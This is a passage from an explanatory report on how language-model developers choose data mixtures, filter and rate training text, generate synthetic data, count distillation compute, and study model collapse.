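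On the Pile, DoReMi's baseline was the dataset's hand-set mixture, which gave more than a fifth of its weight to two collections of scientific papers. The tests were mostly trivia and reading questions, so the mixture had an obvious mistake to correct. On another dataset, where the baseline gave each domain an equal share, the first round of DoReMi did no better than the baseline. A second round, starting from the first round's shares, matched a mixture that others had tuned on the test tasks.

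In 2024, Google DeepMind extended excess loss to models that learn from images and captions, with a method called joint example selection (JEST). These models learn to match each picture with its own caption among all the captions in a batch, so a photograph of a spaniel is harder to match when the batch contains other spaniels than when it contains lorries. JEST scores examples together and builds up a batch of examples that are useful in combination, so it accounts for some of the interactions that individual scores don't capture.

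### Predicting the best mixture from many small ones

DoReMi trains one proxy model for a long time. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, trained many tiny models briefly and fitted a formula to the results. The simplest version is a linear regression,

y = ω_0 + ω_1x_1 + … + ω_nx_n,

where y is the target loss, x_i is the share of domain i, and the coefficients ω come from the fit. The developer then predicts the loss of a very large number of untried mixtures, which takes seconds, and trains the large model on the best.

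Suppose a developer cares equally about web text and code and trains three small models. The numbers are invented.

| Share of code | Share of web text | Target loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 3.10 |
| 50% | 50% | 2.90 |
| 90% | 10% | 3.02 |

If c is the share of code, the parabola through these points is

L = 2.90 − 0.1(c − 0.5) + (c − 0.5)².

The parabola has its minimum at c = 0.55, so the developer should use 55% code. The predicted loss there is 2.8975, only 0.0025 lower than with an equal split. A straight line fitted to the same points slopes downwards and puts the best mixture at 100% code, where the parabola predicts a loss of 3.10. A linear fit always puts the best mixture at an extreme unless all the coefficients are equal.

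Liu and colleagues got better predictions from a regression that combines many decision trees and can capture such curves. They trained 512 models of one million parameters on a billion tokens each, which took about 2% of the compute needed to train a single billion-parameter model. To guard against errors in the fit, they averaged the 100 mixtures that the regression predicted would do best. A billion-parameter model trained on this average had a lower loss than any of 64 others trained on different mixtures. At 7 billion parameters and up to 100 billion tokens, their mixture also did better on most tasks than a mixture chosen by people.

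One study found that the share of general web pages predicted good benchmark results better than the share of Wikipedia, which developers have traditionally favoured. DoReMi also moved weight from Wikipedia to web text.

### Training a model to rate data

Instead of relying on a formula for usefulness, Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *DataRater*, trained a model to rate data by the results of learning from it. The rater is a network of 50 million parameters that gives each document x a score φ(x). It learns as follows:

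1. Score the documents in a batch and turn the scores into weights that add up to 1, with weight(x) = e^φ(x) / Σ e^φ(x′).
2. Update a language model on the batch, with each document's contribution multiplied by its weight.
3. After two such updates, measure the language model's loss on held-out text.
4. Work backwards through both updates to find how a small change in the rater's own parameters would have altered that loss, and adjust them to reduce it.

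The last step computes a meta-gradient, the gradient of a training run's outcome with respect to the run's settings. Calian and colleagues averaged the meta-gradient over eight language models of 400 million parameters. Once trained, the rater discards the lowest-scoring text in each batch.

The best share of the data to discard was different for each of the three corpora tested. It was 75% for the Pile, 50% for an uncleaned version of C4, and 10% for C4 itself, which had already been filtered with strict rules. The rater had learned to reject garbled characters, transcription errors, long tables of numbers and private encryption keys. It also rejected text in languages other than English, presumably because the held-out text was nearly all English.

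For billion-parameter models, filtering cut the compute needed to match ordinary training by up to 46.6%, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.9. The gains on C4 were small, and some test results got worse. The 46.6% figure counts the compute used to run the rater but not to train it, and training it took 58.4% of the compute needed for a billion-parameter model. Filtering therefore saves compute overall only if the rater is used for several such models or for a larger one.

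### Uniform sampling as a baseline

All these methods beat some baseline in the papers that proposed them. In *Advancement or Acceleration?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared five mixture methods with uniform sampling, which gives every domain an equal share. They trained each 160-million-parameter model five times on a sample of SlimPajama, a corpus with seven domains including web pages, code, books and Wikipedia.

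They report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

| Method | Average perplexity (lower is better) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| TANDEM | 19.66 | 0.15 |
| Skill-It | 19.68 | 0.16 |
| Uniform | 19.71 | 0.17 |
| Aioli | 19.77 | 0.15 |
| RegMix | 19.80 | 0.12 |
| DoGE | 20.17 | 0.16 |

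The best method's lead of 0.05 is well within the variation between runs. DoGE was worse than uniform sampling by nearly three standard deviations. It reduced perplexity on C4 from 49.67 to 42.42 but raised it on Wikipedia from 20.00 to 23.92. RegMix was 3.5 points ahead partway through training, but the lead had disappeared by the end.

Wang and colleagues cite two earlier studies with similar results. In a 2025 comparison, optimized mixtures did not always beat uniform ones. In a 2024 study of large-scale selection, elaborate rules barely beat random sampling and sometimes did worse.

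### Advancement and acceleration

Wang and colleagues explain these results by separating two benefits of better data: advancement, which improves the best result the model could ever reach, and acceleration, which lets the model reach the same result with less training. Formally, let E_α(w) be the error on the target after training on mixture w with a budget of α. Mixture w gives advancement if E_α(w) is lower than the baseline's error as α grows without limit, and acceleration if it reaches some error level with a smaller α than the baseline does.

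A compute-equivalent gain is a finite number under acceleration, because a model trained on the old corpus would eventually reach the new score with enough compute. There may be no such number under advancement, since that model might never reach the score, however much compute the developer used.

Choosing data gives a lasting advantage only if it corrects a mismatch between the training data and the target. With unlimited data, training on a mixture of two domains minimizes w_1L_1 + w_2L_2, where L_1 and L_2 are the losses on the domains and w_1 and w_2 are their shares of the mixture. The developer wants to minimize v_1L_1 + v_2L_2, where v_1 and v_2 express how much each domain matters. If the shares already equal those values, training minimizes exactly what the developer cares about, so no other mixture can do better in the long run.

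In the SlimPajama experiment, the target gave all seven domains equal weight, so the baseline, uniform sampling, was by construction the best possible mixture in the long run. The result shows that five optimizers produced no lasting improvement when the baseline already matched the target, and that an early lead can be misleading. It doesn't show that developers should mix their corpora evenly.

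### The teacher-student model

Wang and colleagues worked out how these effects change with the training budget for a perceptron, a much simpler model than a language model, which divides inputs into two classes with a flat boundary. A fixed "teacher" perceptron labels random inputs, and a "student" perceptron is trained to recover the teacher's boundary from those labels. This system is simple enough for equations from statistical physics to predict the student's error, and simulations with 200 input dimensions closely matched the predictions.

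The mixture experiment had two domains, each with its own teacher, and added irrelevant variation to one domain to make its boundary harder to find. The target weighted both domains equally. With few examples, the student did better when it saw more of the harder domain. As the number of examples grew, this advantage vanished and an equal split became best. In the invented example of web text and code, the advantage of using 55% code could also be temporary, in which case the best share would drift back to 50% in a long run.

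In the selection setup, a training teacher labels the examples, but the developer wants the student to agree with a target teacher whose boundary is at an angle φ to the training teacher's. A selection rule scores each example by its distance from the target boundary, adds a penalty if its label conflicts with the target teacher's, and keeps the examples with the lowest scores.

When φ is zero, selection can't improve on training on all the examples. When φ is larger, a student that trains on all the examples copies the wrong teacher and has an error of φ/π, with φ in radians. A student that trains only on examples where the teachers agree learns a boundary halfway between theirs, with an error of φ/(2π). At an angle of 60 degrees, selection cuts the error from a third to a sixth, and more unselected data would never close that gap. The error can't reach zero because selection removes wrong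 labels without correcting them.

### Measuring the gap in advance

Developers can't observe the distributions behind their data directly, so Wang and colleagues proposed the Δ-diagnostic, a measurement from one ordinary training run. It rests on the idea that a model should do about as well on the target as on its own training data if the two are alike. For a single target, the formula reduces to

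Δ = |(T − S) − (T_ref − S_ref)|,

where T is the loss on the target and S the loss on text that the model has already seen in training. T_ref and S_ref are the losses of a reference model on the same documents. Subtracting them corrects for the fact that some text is harder to predict than other text. If the model's losses are 2.5 and 2.0 and the reference model's are 2.6 and 2.3, Δ is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. With several domains, the developer weights the losses by their shares, calculates the difference for each domain and adds up the absolute values.

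They then created two kinds of gap. In one test, they removed the CommonCrawl domain from the training data and made it the target. In the other, they cut the corpus to 300 million tokens, so uniform sampling repeated the small domains many times and the model overfitted to them. The table gives perplexities for 160-million-parameter models, and the last two columns compare TANDEM with uniform sampling at two model sizes.

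| Setting | Δ | Uniform | Five mixture methods | TANDEM's gain, 160 million | TANDEM's gain, 1.1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gap | 0.076 | 19.71 | 19.66 to 20.17 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| CommonCrawl as target | 0.468 | 49.19 | 40.17 to 41.08 | 8.95 | 5.31 |
| Small corpus | 0.649 | 28.60 | 26.02 to 28.24 | 2.58 | 2.29 |

Every method beat uniform sampling when there was a gap, and the lead on CommonCrawl showed no sign of shrinking during training. But a good mixture was easy to guess in that test, because C4 is a cleaned web crawl and was still in the training data. Any developer would have given it a larger share, yet the comparison did not include a sensible mixture chosen by hand.

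The most informative test involved selection, because only the target changed. Wang and colleagues trained TinyLlama on mathematical web pages and compared methods for selecting 60% of a pool of 5 billion tokens. The model averaged 17.2% on eight benchmarks when trained on the whole pool and 16.4% with random selection. When the target was more web pages of the same kind, Δ was 0.016 and the Rho-1 method scored 14.5%. When the target was MetaMath and MAmmoTH, two collections of worked problems, Δ was 0.158 and Rho-1 scored 27.1%. The same change of target raised the score of BLADE, another selection method, from 17.5% to 31.3%. Methods that don't use a target did not improve.

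This also explains why Lin and colleagues found such large gains. Their reference model was trained on worked problems and their tests were mostly similar problems, while the raw pages were ordinary web text. When Wang and colleagues blended the two targets in different proportions, BLADE's advantage over training on the full pool grew steadily with Δ, from 0.3 to 14.1 points. They did not report a model trained directly on the worked problems, so it isn't clear how much better selection is than adding those problems to the training data.

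A developer has to compare Δ with a control run at the same stage of training, because the value of Δ with no gap rose from 0.003 after a tenth of training to 0.076 at the halfway point. Wang and colleagues count a gap as real if Δ exceeds the control value by more than three standard deviations. At the halfway point, Δ for their gaps exceeded it by more than a hundred standard deviations, but the standard deviation measures only the small differences between repeated runs. A low Δ is weaker evidence than a high one, because two different kinds of text can happen to have similar losses.

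The language model experiments are also too short to show what happens in the long run. A mixture run had 40,000 steps of eight 2,048-token sequences each, or about 655 million tokens. That is 4 tokens per parameter for the smaller model and 0.6 for the larger one, compared with the usual optimum of about 20. The theory supports the claim that some gains would last indefinitely, but the experiments show only that they lasted to the end of these runs. The same research group also developed both TANDEM and BLADE, the strongest methods in the tests, and had to rebuild Rho-1 from its published description.

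Calian and colleagues' rater fits the theory reasonably well. They trained it to speed up learning on held-out text. Because that text came from the same corpus as the training data, Wang and colleagues' account predicts only acceleration. Models trained on the filtered Pile and uncleaned C4 did finish ahead on the held-out text, but only after a fixed run of about 20 tokens per parameter, and a much longer run might have erased the difference. Calian and colleagues also tested the models on Wikipedia and five benchmarks, which differ from the training corpora, so some of the gains there could be advancement.

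### Can pruning beat the scaling law?

Sorscher and colleagues had reached a more optimistic conclusion with the same kind of perceptron. Normally, error falls as a power of the number of training examples. In the perceptron, it is inversely proportional to that number, so halving the error takes twice as many examples. They argued that most of those examples are redundant. If a developer could rank them perfectly and keep only the hardest, the error would fall exponentially, and each halving would take only a fixed number of extra examples. Ten halvings would take ten such additions instead of 1,024 times the data.

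The advantage lasts only if the developer keeps a smaller fraction of the examples as the pool grows. If the fraction stays the same, the error falls quickly at first and then follows the power law again. The advantage also requires plenty of data, because with a small pool it is better to keep the easy examples so that the model learns the basics.

A lasting advantage also requires an extremely good ranking of the examples. In the theory, a preliminary student model does the ranking, and its decision boundary may be at an angle to the teacher's. If the angle is 10 degrees, keeping less than 24% of the data eventually brings no benefit. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46%. Past this limit, the error follows a power law again.

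Sorscher and colleagues found that image networks improved faster than a power law on three datasets, including ImageNet. But the best methods could discard only about 20% of ImageNet without reducing accuracy. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that pruning by scores generally fails when it keeps 30% or less of the data, the range where exponential gains would have to occur.

The two perceptron results are compatible because they compare different things. Sorscher and colleagues asked how fast the error fell as the number of examples left after pruning grew. Wang and colleagues asked whether a pruned version of a fixed pool could beat the whole pool. With no gap, the pruned version can't beat the whole pool, but it can come close with far fewer examples. Wang and colleagues would call beating the power law an acceleration, since the student would approach zero error either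 way.

An acceleration can still be very valuable. Wang and colleagues are right that its advantage at a given budget eventually vanishes, because both errors approach the same limit, but the saving in data needed to reach a given error can keep growing. For a developer who will never come close to that limit, the saving may matter more than the limit. It is unknown whether anything similar is possible for language models. The theory assumes that every example has a correct label, but even a perfect language model can't predict exactly what a person will write next. DoReMi and DataRater gave language models roughly twofold gains at one budget, which doesn't show that the loss falls faster as the budget grows.

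### Do choices made with small models carry over?

Mixture regression and raters save compute only if data that is better for a small model is also better for a large one. Liu and colleagues assume that mixtures rank in the same order at both sizes, which they call rank invariance. They tested this by using their million-parameter models to rank 64 mixtures for billion-parameter models. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 97%.

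That correlation is strong evidence that a tiny model can identify bad mixtures, but weaker evidence that it can pick the best of several good ones. The 64 mixtures included very unbalanced ones, and the best and worst models differed by 14.6 percentage points on one benchmark, so ranking them nearly correctly is fairly easy. A developer usually has to choose between sensible mixtures that may differ by less than the variation between runs, as they did on SlimPajama. Liu and colleagues also ranked the mixtures by loss on a single web domain, so the correlation may not apply to other targets.

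Other results on transfer between model sizes are mixed. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, a 280-million-parameter proxy gave most of the weight to the Pile's general web domain, while a billion-parameter proxy favoured OpenWebText. The researchers suggest that several mixtures may be about equally good, which would make the disagreement harmless. Calian and colleagues trained their rater using 400-million-parameter models. It improved 73 of 84 results for models of 50 million to a billion parameters, and the best share of data to discard was the same at every size. *FastMix* (2026) cites other theoretical and experimental work that supports transfer, and reports cutting the search for a mixture from hundreds of GPU-hours to about one.

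In the perceptron results, the best mixture for a short run favours the harder domain, and that preference fades as training continues. A proxy that trains briefly could therefore recommend a mixture that is less suited to a longer run. Reflection found a similar shift in web filtering, where the best share of text to keep rose with scale. Testing each mixture at several model sizes and training lengths, as Reflection does with its filters, takes more compute than using one tiny proxy but can reveal whether the ranking of mixtures changes.

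## Can models write better training data than they were given?

Language models can try to repair badly written pages and write new ones, which filtering existing documents can't do. Training text written by a model is called synthetic data, and some developers, including Upstage, now rely on it heavily.

### Rewriting, generating and distilling

In rewriting, a developer gives an existing model, the generator, a document and an instruction, such as to restate it in the style of an encyclopedia or to turn it into questions and answers. The developer filters the results, mixes them with ordinary web text and trains a new model, the student, on the mixture. Suppose a crawl contains this invented post:

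> hi all, 9 yrs keeping bees here in Devon!! reminder NOT to open the hive on cold days. under 10C or so my girls just huddle up & hardly fly, and if u lift the lid the brood gets chilled. CLICK HERE for 20% off smokers

A generator might turn it into this:

> Why should beekeepers avoid opening a hive in cold weather? Below about 10 °C, bees cluster together and rarely fly. Opening the hive lets heat escape and can chill the brood, the developing young.

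The new version drops the advertisement and puts a question before the answer, which is closer to how tests and users prompt a model. It also explains the word "brood", which the post didn't, so the explanation came from the generator. But it leaves out that this was one person's experience in one part of England, and it gives the student less exposure to how people really write. If the generator had written 20 °C by mistake, a reader couldn't tell from the text.

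Rewriting long documents takes extra steps because generators tend to cut their output short. *Kimi K2* (2025), a report by the Chinese company Moonshot AI on its model of that name, describes the company's method. A program splits the document into pieces of about 256 tokens, the generator rewrites them in order with the surrounding text as context, and the program joins the results. A final check compares the meaning of the rewrite with that of the original.

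In *Recycling the Web*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) gave the generator more freedom. They asked a 70-billion-parameter model to treat each web page as a rough draft, work out its purpose, plan a better version and write it. They kept only the 10% of rewrites that a quality classifier scored highest.

A model generating new text starts from a topic or a few seed facts instead of a whole document. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues drew random keywords from a web crawl and had a model write textbooks about them. The chapters averaged about 450 tokens and often ended with exercises. Nearly all the facts in these textbooks come from what the model learned in its own training. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) describes an approach closer to rewriting. It builds new datasets from pretraining documents and applies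 the approach to mathematical reasoning.

Distillation trains the student to imitate a teacher model. In its strict form, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. After "The capital of Australia is", a web page supplies one word, while a teacher might give 90% to Canberra, 7% to Sydney and 3% to everything else. The student's loss at that position is

−Σ q(v) log p(v),

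where q(v) and p(v) are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for token v. This loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Training on text that the teacher has written is a looser form of distillation, because each written word is a random draw from those probabilities. Synthetic data of any kind can therefore pass on some of the generator's knowledge, and its mistakes.

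### From invented stories to rewritten web pages

In the early work, models generated new training text. *TinyStories* (2023) showed that very small models could learn from simple stories written by GPT-4. Microsoft extended the idea to textbook-style material with its Phi models. According to *BeyondWeb* (2025), a paper from the company DatologyAI, Phi models with fewer than 2 billion parameters outperformed models up to ten times their size with a fraction of the training compute. Cosmopedia, an open collection from 2024, contains more than 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories written by an open model.

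This approach needs a capable generator, which is expensive to run, and the student inherits gaps in the generator's knowledge. According to Kang and colleagues, the developers of Phi-4, a later model in the series, consider synthetic text especially good for teaching reasoning but acknowledge that it can leave a model with a weaker grasp of facts.

*Rephrasing the Web* (2024) introduced WRAP, a method in which a fairly small model rewrites web pages, so it doesn't have to supply the facts itself. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained for 300 billion tokens on a mixture of C4 and question-and-answer rewrites predicted text from the Pile better than models trained on twice as much real data. By 2025 rewriting had become the more common approach, and *BeyondWeb* lists Kimi K2, Qwen2.5, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose developers reported using or benefiting from it.

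### How much the student gains

Most of these projects changed several things at once. Later studies varied the synthetic text while holding the student and its training budget fixed. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from Hugging Face, is the largest comparison of instructions and generators. The table compares it with three studies from 2025. B stands for billion.

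| Study | Student's parameters | Training tokens | Synthetic share | Compared with | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | up to 3B | up to 200B | 33% | Unfiltered web crawl | Same loss 5 to 10 times faster |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 1B, 3B, 7B | 29B, 56B, 138B | 50%, 40%, 50% | Strictly filtered web text | 1.0, 1.3 and 2.5 points on 22 tasks |
| *BeyondWeb* | 8B | 180B | 40% | Lightly filtered web text | 7.1 points on 14 tests |
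| Niklaus and colleagues | 1.2B | 21B | 50% | Strictly filtered web text | Up to 3.4 points on 12 tests |

The measured gains from synthetic text depend on the baseline. Kang and colleagues compared theirs with an unfiltered crawl, and they describe one of their rewriting styles as similar to aggressive filtering, so an ordinary quality classifier would presumably have produced some of their speed-up. The speed-up also applies only at larger data budgets.

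Nguyen and colleagues added rewrites to text that had already passed DCLM's filter. For the 7-billion-parameter student, this raised the combined score on 22 tasks from 42.0% to 44.5%, while training on the filtered text alone for twice as long raised it to 45.6%. If the score rises evenly with the logarithm of compute, the rewrites gave a compute-equivalent gain of roughly 1.6 times. The gain was more than twofold on MMLU, where the student reached 44.7% with rewrites and only 42.6% after twice as much training without them.

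*BeyondWeb* reports the largest gains on benchmarks, but DatologyAI sells data curation and was testing its own product. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on its data needed 23.2 billion tokens to match the score that a model trained on lightly filtered data reached after 180 billion, making training 7.7 times as fast. Some of this gain comes from selection, because the company rewrote a carefully chosen part of DCLM's corpus. Nvidia's synthetic data is a tougher comparison because Nvidia also started from selected pages. Against that data, training was 2.7 times as fast and the final score was 2.6 points higher.

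Niklaus and colleagues found that the instruction given to the generator mattered most. Each student trained on equal parts filtered FineWeb pages and rewritten ones. The unmodified pages scored 11.8 on their combined measure, and DCLM's corpus scored 13.8. Rewriting pages as mathematical word problems gave 15.3, as tables 14.8, and as frequently asked questions 14.5. Of eight instructions from earlier work, only Nvidia's instruction to write varied question-and-answer pairs clearly beat DCLM, with a score of 14.6. Summaries scored 13.0 and encyclopedia-style rewrites 13.1, so many kinds of rewriting did no better than a well-filtered crawl. The gain of 3.4 in the table comes from a generator that did better than the one used for these comparisons.

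### Does a larger generator help?

A generator has to be good enough to follow the instruction, but making it larger than that helps little. Kang and colleagues had Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters rewrite the same pages. Models trained on the 8-billion-parameter model's text learned more than those trained on the smallest model's, but the largest model's text was no better, and for rewrites into clean prose it was consistently worse. In *BeyondWeb*, models scored 45.5% when trained without synthetic text, and 47.3%, 48.8% and 49.2% when trained with rewrites from generators of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, respectively.

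Niklaus and colleagues tested Gemma 3 generators from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The score rose from 13.8 with the smallest generator to 15.3 with the 1-billion-parameter version, then fell to 14.8 with the largest, a drop only a little larger than the variation between repeated runs. Student models with 6.2 billion parameters showed a similar pattern, although 21 billion tokens is far too little to train a model of that size fully.

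These results make sense for rewriting, because the source page supplies most of the content. They are weaker evidence about generation, where the generator has to supply the facts. More demanding instructions also require a more capable model. When Niklaus and colleagues used the draft-improving instruction from *Recycling the Web*, increasing the generator from 1 billion to 4 billion parameters raised the score from 13.7 to 14.6.

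Training a generator specifically to rewrite pages may work better than making it larger. *RePro* (2025) trains a small model with rewards for rewriting well and faithfully, and reports twice the gain of the *Recycling the Web* method.

A model's test scores don't predict how useful its text will be as training data. In *BeyondWeb*, OLMo-2 had the lowest scores of four generators and produced the best training text. Niklaus and colleagues suggest that variety in the text is one reason. SmolLM2, their best generator, often failed to finish its worked solutions, while Qwen3 followed the required format every time. But in a sample of 10,000 texts, 7,619 of Qwen3's began with the word "Problem", while SmolLM2's had 1,897 different openings. SmolLM2's developers had also trained it on rewriting tasks, which may explain some of its advantage.

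### Does the source text have to be good?

Good source pages produce better rewrites, but poor ones are still useful. *BeyondWeb* trained models on high-quality web text mixed with rewrites of either the same text or a random sample of pages. The models scored 49.2% with rewrites of the high-quality text, 48.6% with rewrites of the random sample, and 45.6% with random pages that were not rewritten. Rewriting the high-quality text was therefore worthwhile even though the models were also trained on the original.

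Rewriting the pages that filters discard could greatly increase the supply of training text. Nguyen and colleagues found almost no relationship between a page's quality scores before and after rewriting. About 82% of the rewrites in their final mixture came from pages that DCLM's filter would have discarded. For the larger models they trained, adding these rewrites worked at least as well as doubling the pool of web pages the filter could choose from.

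The text mixed with the rewrites matters more than the pages the rewrites came from. In experiments by Niklaus and colleagues, low-quality pages were rewritten as tutorials. Models trained on these tutorials scored 13.0 when the tutorials were mixed with good web text and only 9.6 when they were mixed with the low-quality pages themselves. Good web text alone gave a score of 11.8, so replacing half of it with the tutorials improved the model.

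### What share of synthetic text works best?

The studies agree that student models should also train on text written by people. Kang and colleagues found no speed-up from rewrites alone. In their 2026 experiments, Niklaus and colleagues found that mixing in web text improved results for all four of their new formats, by 2.0 points for tutorials but only 0.1 for mathematical problems.

Researchers disagree about the best share of rewritten text in training data. Kang and colleagues put it at about 30%, although their finer search tested nothing between 20% and 50%. Niklaus and colleagues tried shares from 10% to 90% and got the highest scores between 60% and 80%. The difference probably comes mostly from what they measured. Kang's team measured loss on a broad collection of ordinary English, which favors models trained on ordinary English. Niklaus's team used benchmarks, most of which test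 reading, recalling facts and answering questions. The two teams' baselines also differed in quality.

Textbooks written from keywords should make up a smaller share of the training data. A model trained on a mixture with 33% textbooks overtook one trained on the plain crawl after about 20 billion tokens, while a model trained on 67% textbooks did worse than the crawl-only model. Kang's team connects this to theories that training on model output degrades models. In small experiments, the best share of textbooks was often below 5%. Synthetic text also seemed to help less when the model being trained was larger, though this conclusion extrapolates far beyond the 3-billion-parameter models the team trained.

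### How text with no new facts can help

Everything in a synthetic document comes from its source, the model that wrote it, or chance. A model trained on it can still learn more than one trained on the source, because limited training doesn't extract everything a document contains.

One reason model-written data can help is that it conveys the same information in fewer tokens. DatologyAI tested this by having a generator simply summarize web pages. Models trained with the summaries scored 46.7%, compared with 45.5% for repeating the original pages and 47.1% for adding Cosmopedia's textbooks, which a much larger generator wrote. Condensing information could therefore account for most of the textbooks' benefit. But DatologyAI's full method reached 50.4%, so condensing can't be the only thing that helps.

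Repeating a fact in different words also helps, because a model that reads one sentence ten times may learn the sentence without being able to use the fact in it. *Kimi K2* reports a test in which an early version of the model read encyclopedia text and was scored on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The model scored 23.8% after reading the original text ten times, 27.4% after reading one rewrite ten times, and 28.9% after reading ten different rewrites once each.

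Varied wording therefore accounts for only about 30% of the total improvement. A single rewrite produced the rest, which must come from the rewrite's clearer form or from something the generator added. The result covers one kind of text and one test, but Kimi K2 is much larger than the student models in the other studies, with a trillion parameters, 32 billion active for each token. In the actual training data, Moonshot rewrote each collection at most twice.

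Synthetic text can also resemble the tasks in the target set. Nguyen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter student on Nvidia's question-and-answer text, and it scored 38.0% on MMLU, compared with 25.1% with filtered web pages. The average over the 22 other tasks was nearly the same, at 36.3% and 36.2%. Since 25.1% is no better than guessing, the question-and-answer text may mainly have taught the student how to handle multiple-choice questions.

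The gains in the 2026 study were similarly uneven. Rewriting pages as tables raised the score on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, by 18.7 points, which alone adds about 1.6 points to the 12-test average. Scores on HellaSwag and on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell below DCLM's. Leaked questions probably don't explain the gains, because the rewritten corpus had fewer documents that overlapped with the tests than the web pages did.

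Finally, the generator can add knowledge of its own. One page rewritten for *Recycling the Web* was spam, with random words around search phrases such as "insert excel into onenote". The 70-billion-parameter generator turned it into a guide with three methods for putting a spreadsheet into OneNote, a note-taking program. Every instruction came from the generator, so this is distillation, even though the procedure is called rewriting. The added knowledge seems to have helped overall, since the 7-billion-parameter student's score on a group of knowledge tests rose from 51.3% to 54.3%. But the researchers did not check the rewrites for factual errors.

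It is harder to show that a student can outperform its generator by training on the generator's text. In DatologyAI's comparison, the generators scored between 60% and 67% on general benchmarks, while their students scored about 50%. Niklaus and colleagues found gains of about 5 points for students of several sizes, some larger than the generator, but those students trained on only 21 billion tokens, far fewer than a typical released generator has seen. The controlled studies show that models can write text from which a less trained model learns faster, but not that such text can produce a model better than the best existing ones.

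### Counting the teacher's compute

A compute-equivalent gain normally covers only the student's training. Including the other costs gives

net gain = C′ / (C + (G + T)/n),

where C is the compute for training the student and C′ is what the old method would need to reach the same score. G is the compute for writing the synthetic text, T is the compute for training the teacher, and n is the number of students that share those costs.

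DistilBERT took 3% of BERT's training compute, but its gain depends heavily on whether the teacher's training compute is counted. Without it, and with C′ set to BERT's full compute, the gain is 1/0.03, or about 33. This is a slight overestimate because DistilBERT didn't quite match BERT's performance. The table shows the gain when BERT's training compute is included, but leaves out the compute for running BERT as a teacher.

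| Students sharing the cost of BERT | Net gain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 25 |
| BERT counted as free | 33 |

Distillation saves resources only when many student models share one teacher, or when the teacher already exists for another purpose. That saving also makes distillation attractive to companies trying to catch up with a rival.

Developers usually produce synthetic text with an existing generator, so the main extra compute is for generation (G). Writing a token takes about 2 operations per generator parameter, and training on it takes about 6 per student parameter. If the student reads each synthetic token once, generation and training take about the same compute when the generator is three times the student's size.

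The next table applies this to three of the studies, assuming that each synthetic corpus trains only one student. It leaves out the compute for reading the source pages, so the true net gains would be lower. The generator size for *BeyondWeb* is an assumption.

| Study | Generator | Student | Gain before | Writing compute as a multiple of training compute | Gain after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 7B | 1B | 5 to 10 | 0.8 | 2.8 to 5.6 |
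| *BeyondWeb* | 8B | 8B | 7.7 | 0.1 | 6.8 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 70B | 7B | 1.6 | 9.7 | 0.15 |

The method in *Recycling the Web* uses so much compute because its generator is large and wrote about 400 billion tokens, of which the team kept a tenth. A developer would have to use the text for about 16 training runs of the same size, or for much larger ones, before the method saved any compute. The researchers acknowledge this and argue that developers can spread the compute over several models. Including the generator's own training would add far more, since training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than a thousand times the student's budget.

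Generating synthetic data takes much less compute with a small model. Niklaus and colleagues used SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, to write FinePhrase, an open dataset of 486 billion tokens. This took about 14,700 GPU-hours, compared with about 352,000 for the text in *Recycling the Web*. In one of their experiments, writing the synthetic half of the student's training data with SmolLM2 would take about a quarter of the compute used to train the student. A 27-billion-parameter generator would take nearly four times the student's training compute and would probably not improve the result.

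Leaving out the compute used by teacher models also affects estimates of how fast AI software improves. Studies of released models usually count only the compute for each model's own training, so a model that learned from a teacher looks extremely efficient. Epoch AI thinks this could explain part of the measured progress. But it notes that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress, so the teachers' uncounted compute is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

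## Does training on model output make models worse?

The studies of rewritten text covered one round, in which a generator wrote text and a student learned from it. If the student's text then goes into another model's training data, and the cycle repeats many times, errors could build up. Researchers call the resulting decline model collapse.

### Collapse in a normal distribution

In the simplest case, a researcher draws n numbers from a normal distribution with variance σ², fits a new normal distribution to them, draws n new numbers from the fit, and repeats.

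A maximum-likelihood fit takes the average of the sample as the mean, and the average squared distance from that mean as the variance. The sample mean lies closer to the sampled numbers than the true mean does, so the fitted variance comes out slightly too small on average. Its expected value is (1 − 1/n)σ². The same thing happens in every round, so after k rounds

expected variance = (1 − 1/n)^k σ².

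With n = 100, about 37% of the variance is left after 100 rounds.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n keeps the average variance constant but doesn't prevent collapse. Each round then multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1. A 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99%, so random changes in both directions reduce the variance of a typical run. After 100 rounds with n = 100, the median run has about 36% of its variance left, while a few runs with very large variances keep the average up. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that the variance converges to zero with probability one.

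Rare items disappear first. If an item makes up a fraction q of the data, a sample of n items misses it with probability (1 − q)^n. This probability is about 37% for an item expected to appear once, however large the sample is, and 0.7% for one expected to appear five times. A model that only copies the frequencies in its sample can never produce an item missing from that sample.

Collapse in this sense can be extremely slow. With n samples per round, the expected variance takes about 0.69n rounds to halve, which is hundreds of billions of rounds for a trillion samples. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar calculation for copied frequencies and concludes that total collapse poses "virtually no present threat". But a larger sample doesn't make an item that appears only once in it less likely to disappear. Language models also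 generalize from their data instead of just copying frequencies, so neither calculation predicts how fast they would lose knowledge.

### The experiment with language models

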